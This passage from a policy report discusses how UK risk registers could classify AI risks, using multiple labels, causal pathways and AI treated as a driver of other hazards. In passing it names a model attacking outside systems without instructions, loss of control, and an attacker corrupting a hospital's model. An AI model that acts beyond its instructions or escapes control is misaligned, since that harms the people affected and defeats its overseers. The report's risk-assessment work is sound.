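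Coders in the study of incidents involving children agreed more on the harm than on its cause, which is the most useful clue for registers. This is only one study, but the result is plausible because news reports usually describe what happened to the victims in more detail than why a system failed. Future risks are probably harder to classify, since assessors have to imagine both the harm and its cause.

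Disagreement between coders matters most when they mislabel one category more often than the other. Suppose a database contains 100 cases of misuse and 100 malfunctions. If coders label 20 of the misuse cases as malfunctions and 5 of the malfunctions as misuse, the database will show 85 cases of misuse and 115 malfunctions. Malfunctions would then seem about a third more common than misuse, although the two are equally common.

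### Multiple labels, causal pathways and AI as a driver

One solution is to give each risk several labels. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, gives each incident one or more domain labels and a causal label. The causal label is based on whether a person or an AI system caused the incident, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. Sidhu and colleagues think several classifications can be useful together because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, offers several, though nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

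Multiple labels would let a reader find the Hugging Face breach under both cyber attacks and loss of control. But if the breach counted fully in both domains, their totals would add up to more than the number of incidents. Compilers should therefore rank each entry once and use the labels only to check which domains the list covers. If a list must cover seven domains and one entry belongs to two of them, six entries may be enough, which frees a place for a risk from any domain. Risk owners might then add doubtful labels to make their entries look more useful, so somebody independent should check the labels.

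Compilers could also define entries by causal pathway, the route from the first failure to the harm. Separate entries might cover a person who uses a model to make a pathogen, a model that attacks outside systems without instructions, and an attacker who corrupts a hospital's model. If compilers assign each event to only one pathway, they can add up the expected number of events without counting any twice. They can also see more easily which safeguard could prevent each kind of event.

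The drawback is that a broad risk splits into many pathways, each less likely than the risk itself. A fixed probability bar could exclude all of them, as in the 20% example. Compilers should therefore apply the bar to the combined probability of a group and use the separate pathways for planning. They would also need an entry for pathways nobody has thought of, although its probability would be largely a guess.

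The UK's requirement for risk owners treats AI as a driver, something that changes the likelihood or impact of other risks. This works well when AI is a tool or a condition that worsens another hazard. For example, specialists in infectious disease are well placed to judge how much AI advice would help someone cause an outbreak. But the matrix could fail to reflect their conclusion. If AI raised the chance of an attack over two years from 6% to 20%, the attack's likelihood score would stay at 4.

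Owners could instead record each likelihood as a percentage, with and without the effect of AI, and the Cabinet Office could add up the differences. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to the likelihood of each of 40 risks. Each owner might think this unimportant, but together the increases mean 0.2 more emergencies on average over the assessment period. Some differences could be negative, because AI can also help people design vaccines, as the Chronic Risks Analysis points out.

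Recording AI as a driver does not cover harms that have no acute entry, which seem to include loss of control. The most practical approach for the UK would be to add a few acute entries for emergencies that AI systems cause themselves and treat AI as a driver everywhere else. DSIT could keep the full set of pathways in its AI risk register and name the department responsible for the consequences of each. One team should compare the two registers for gaps and double counting.
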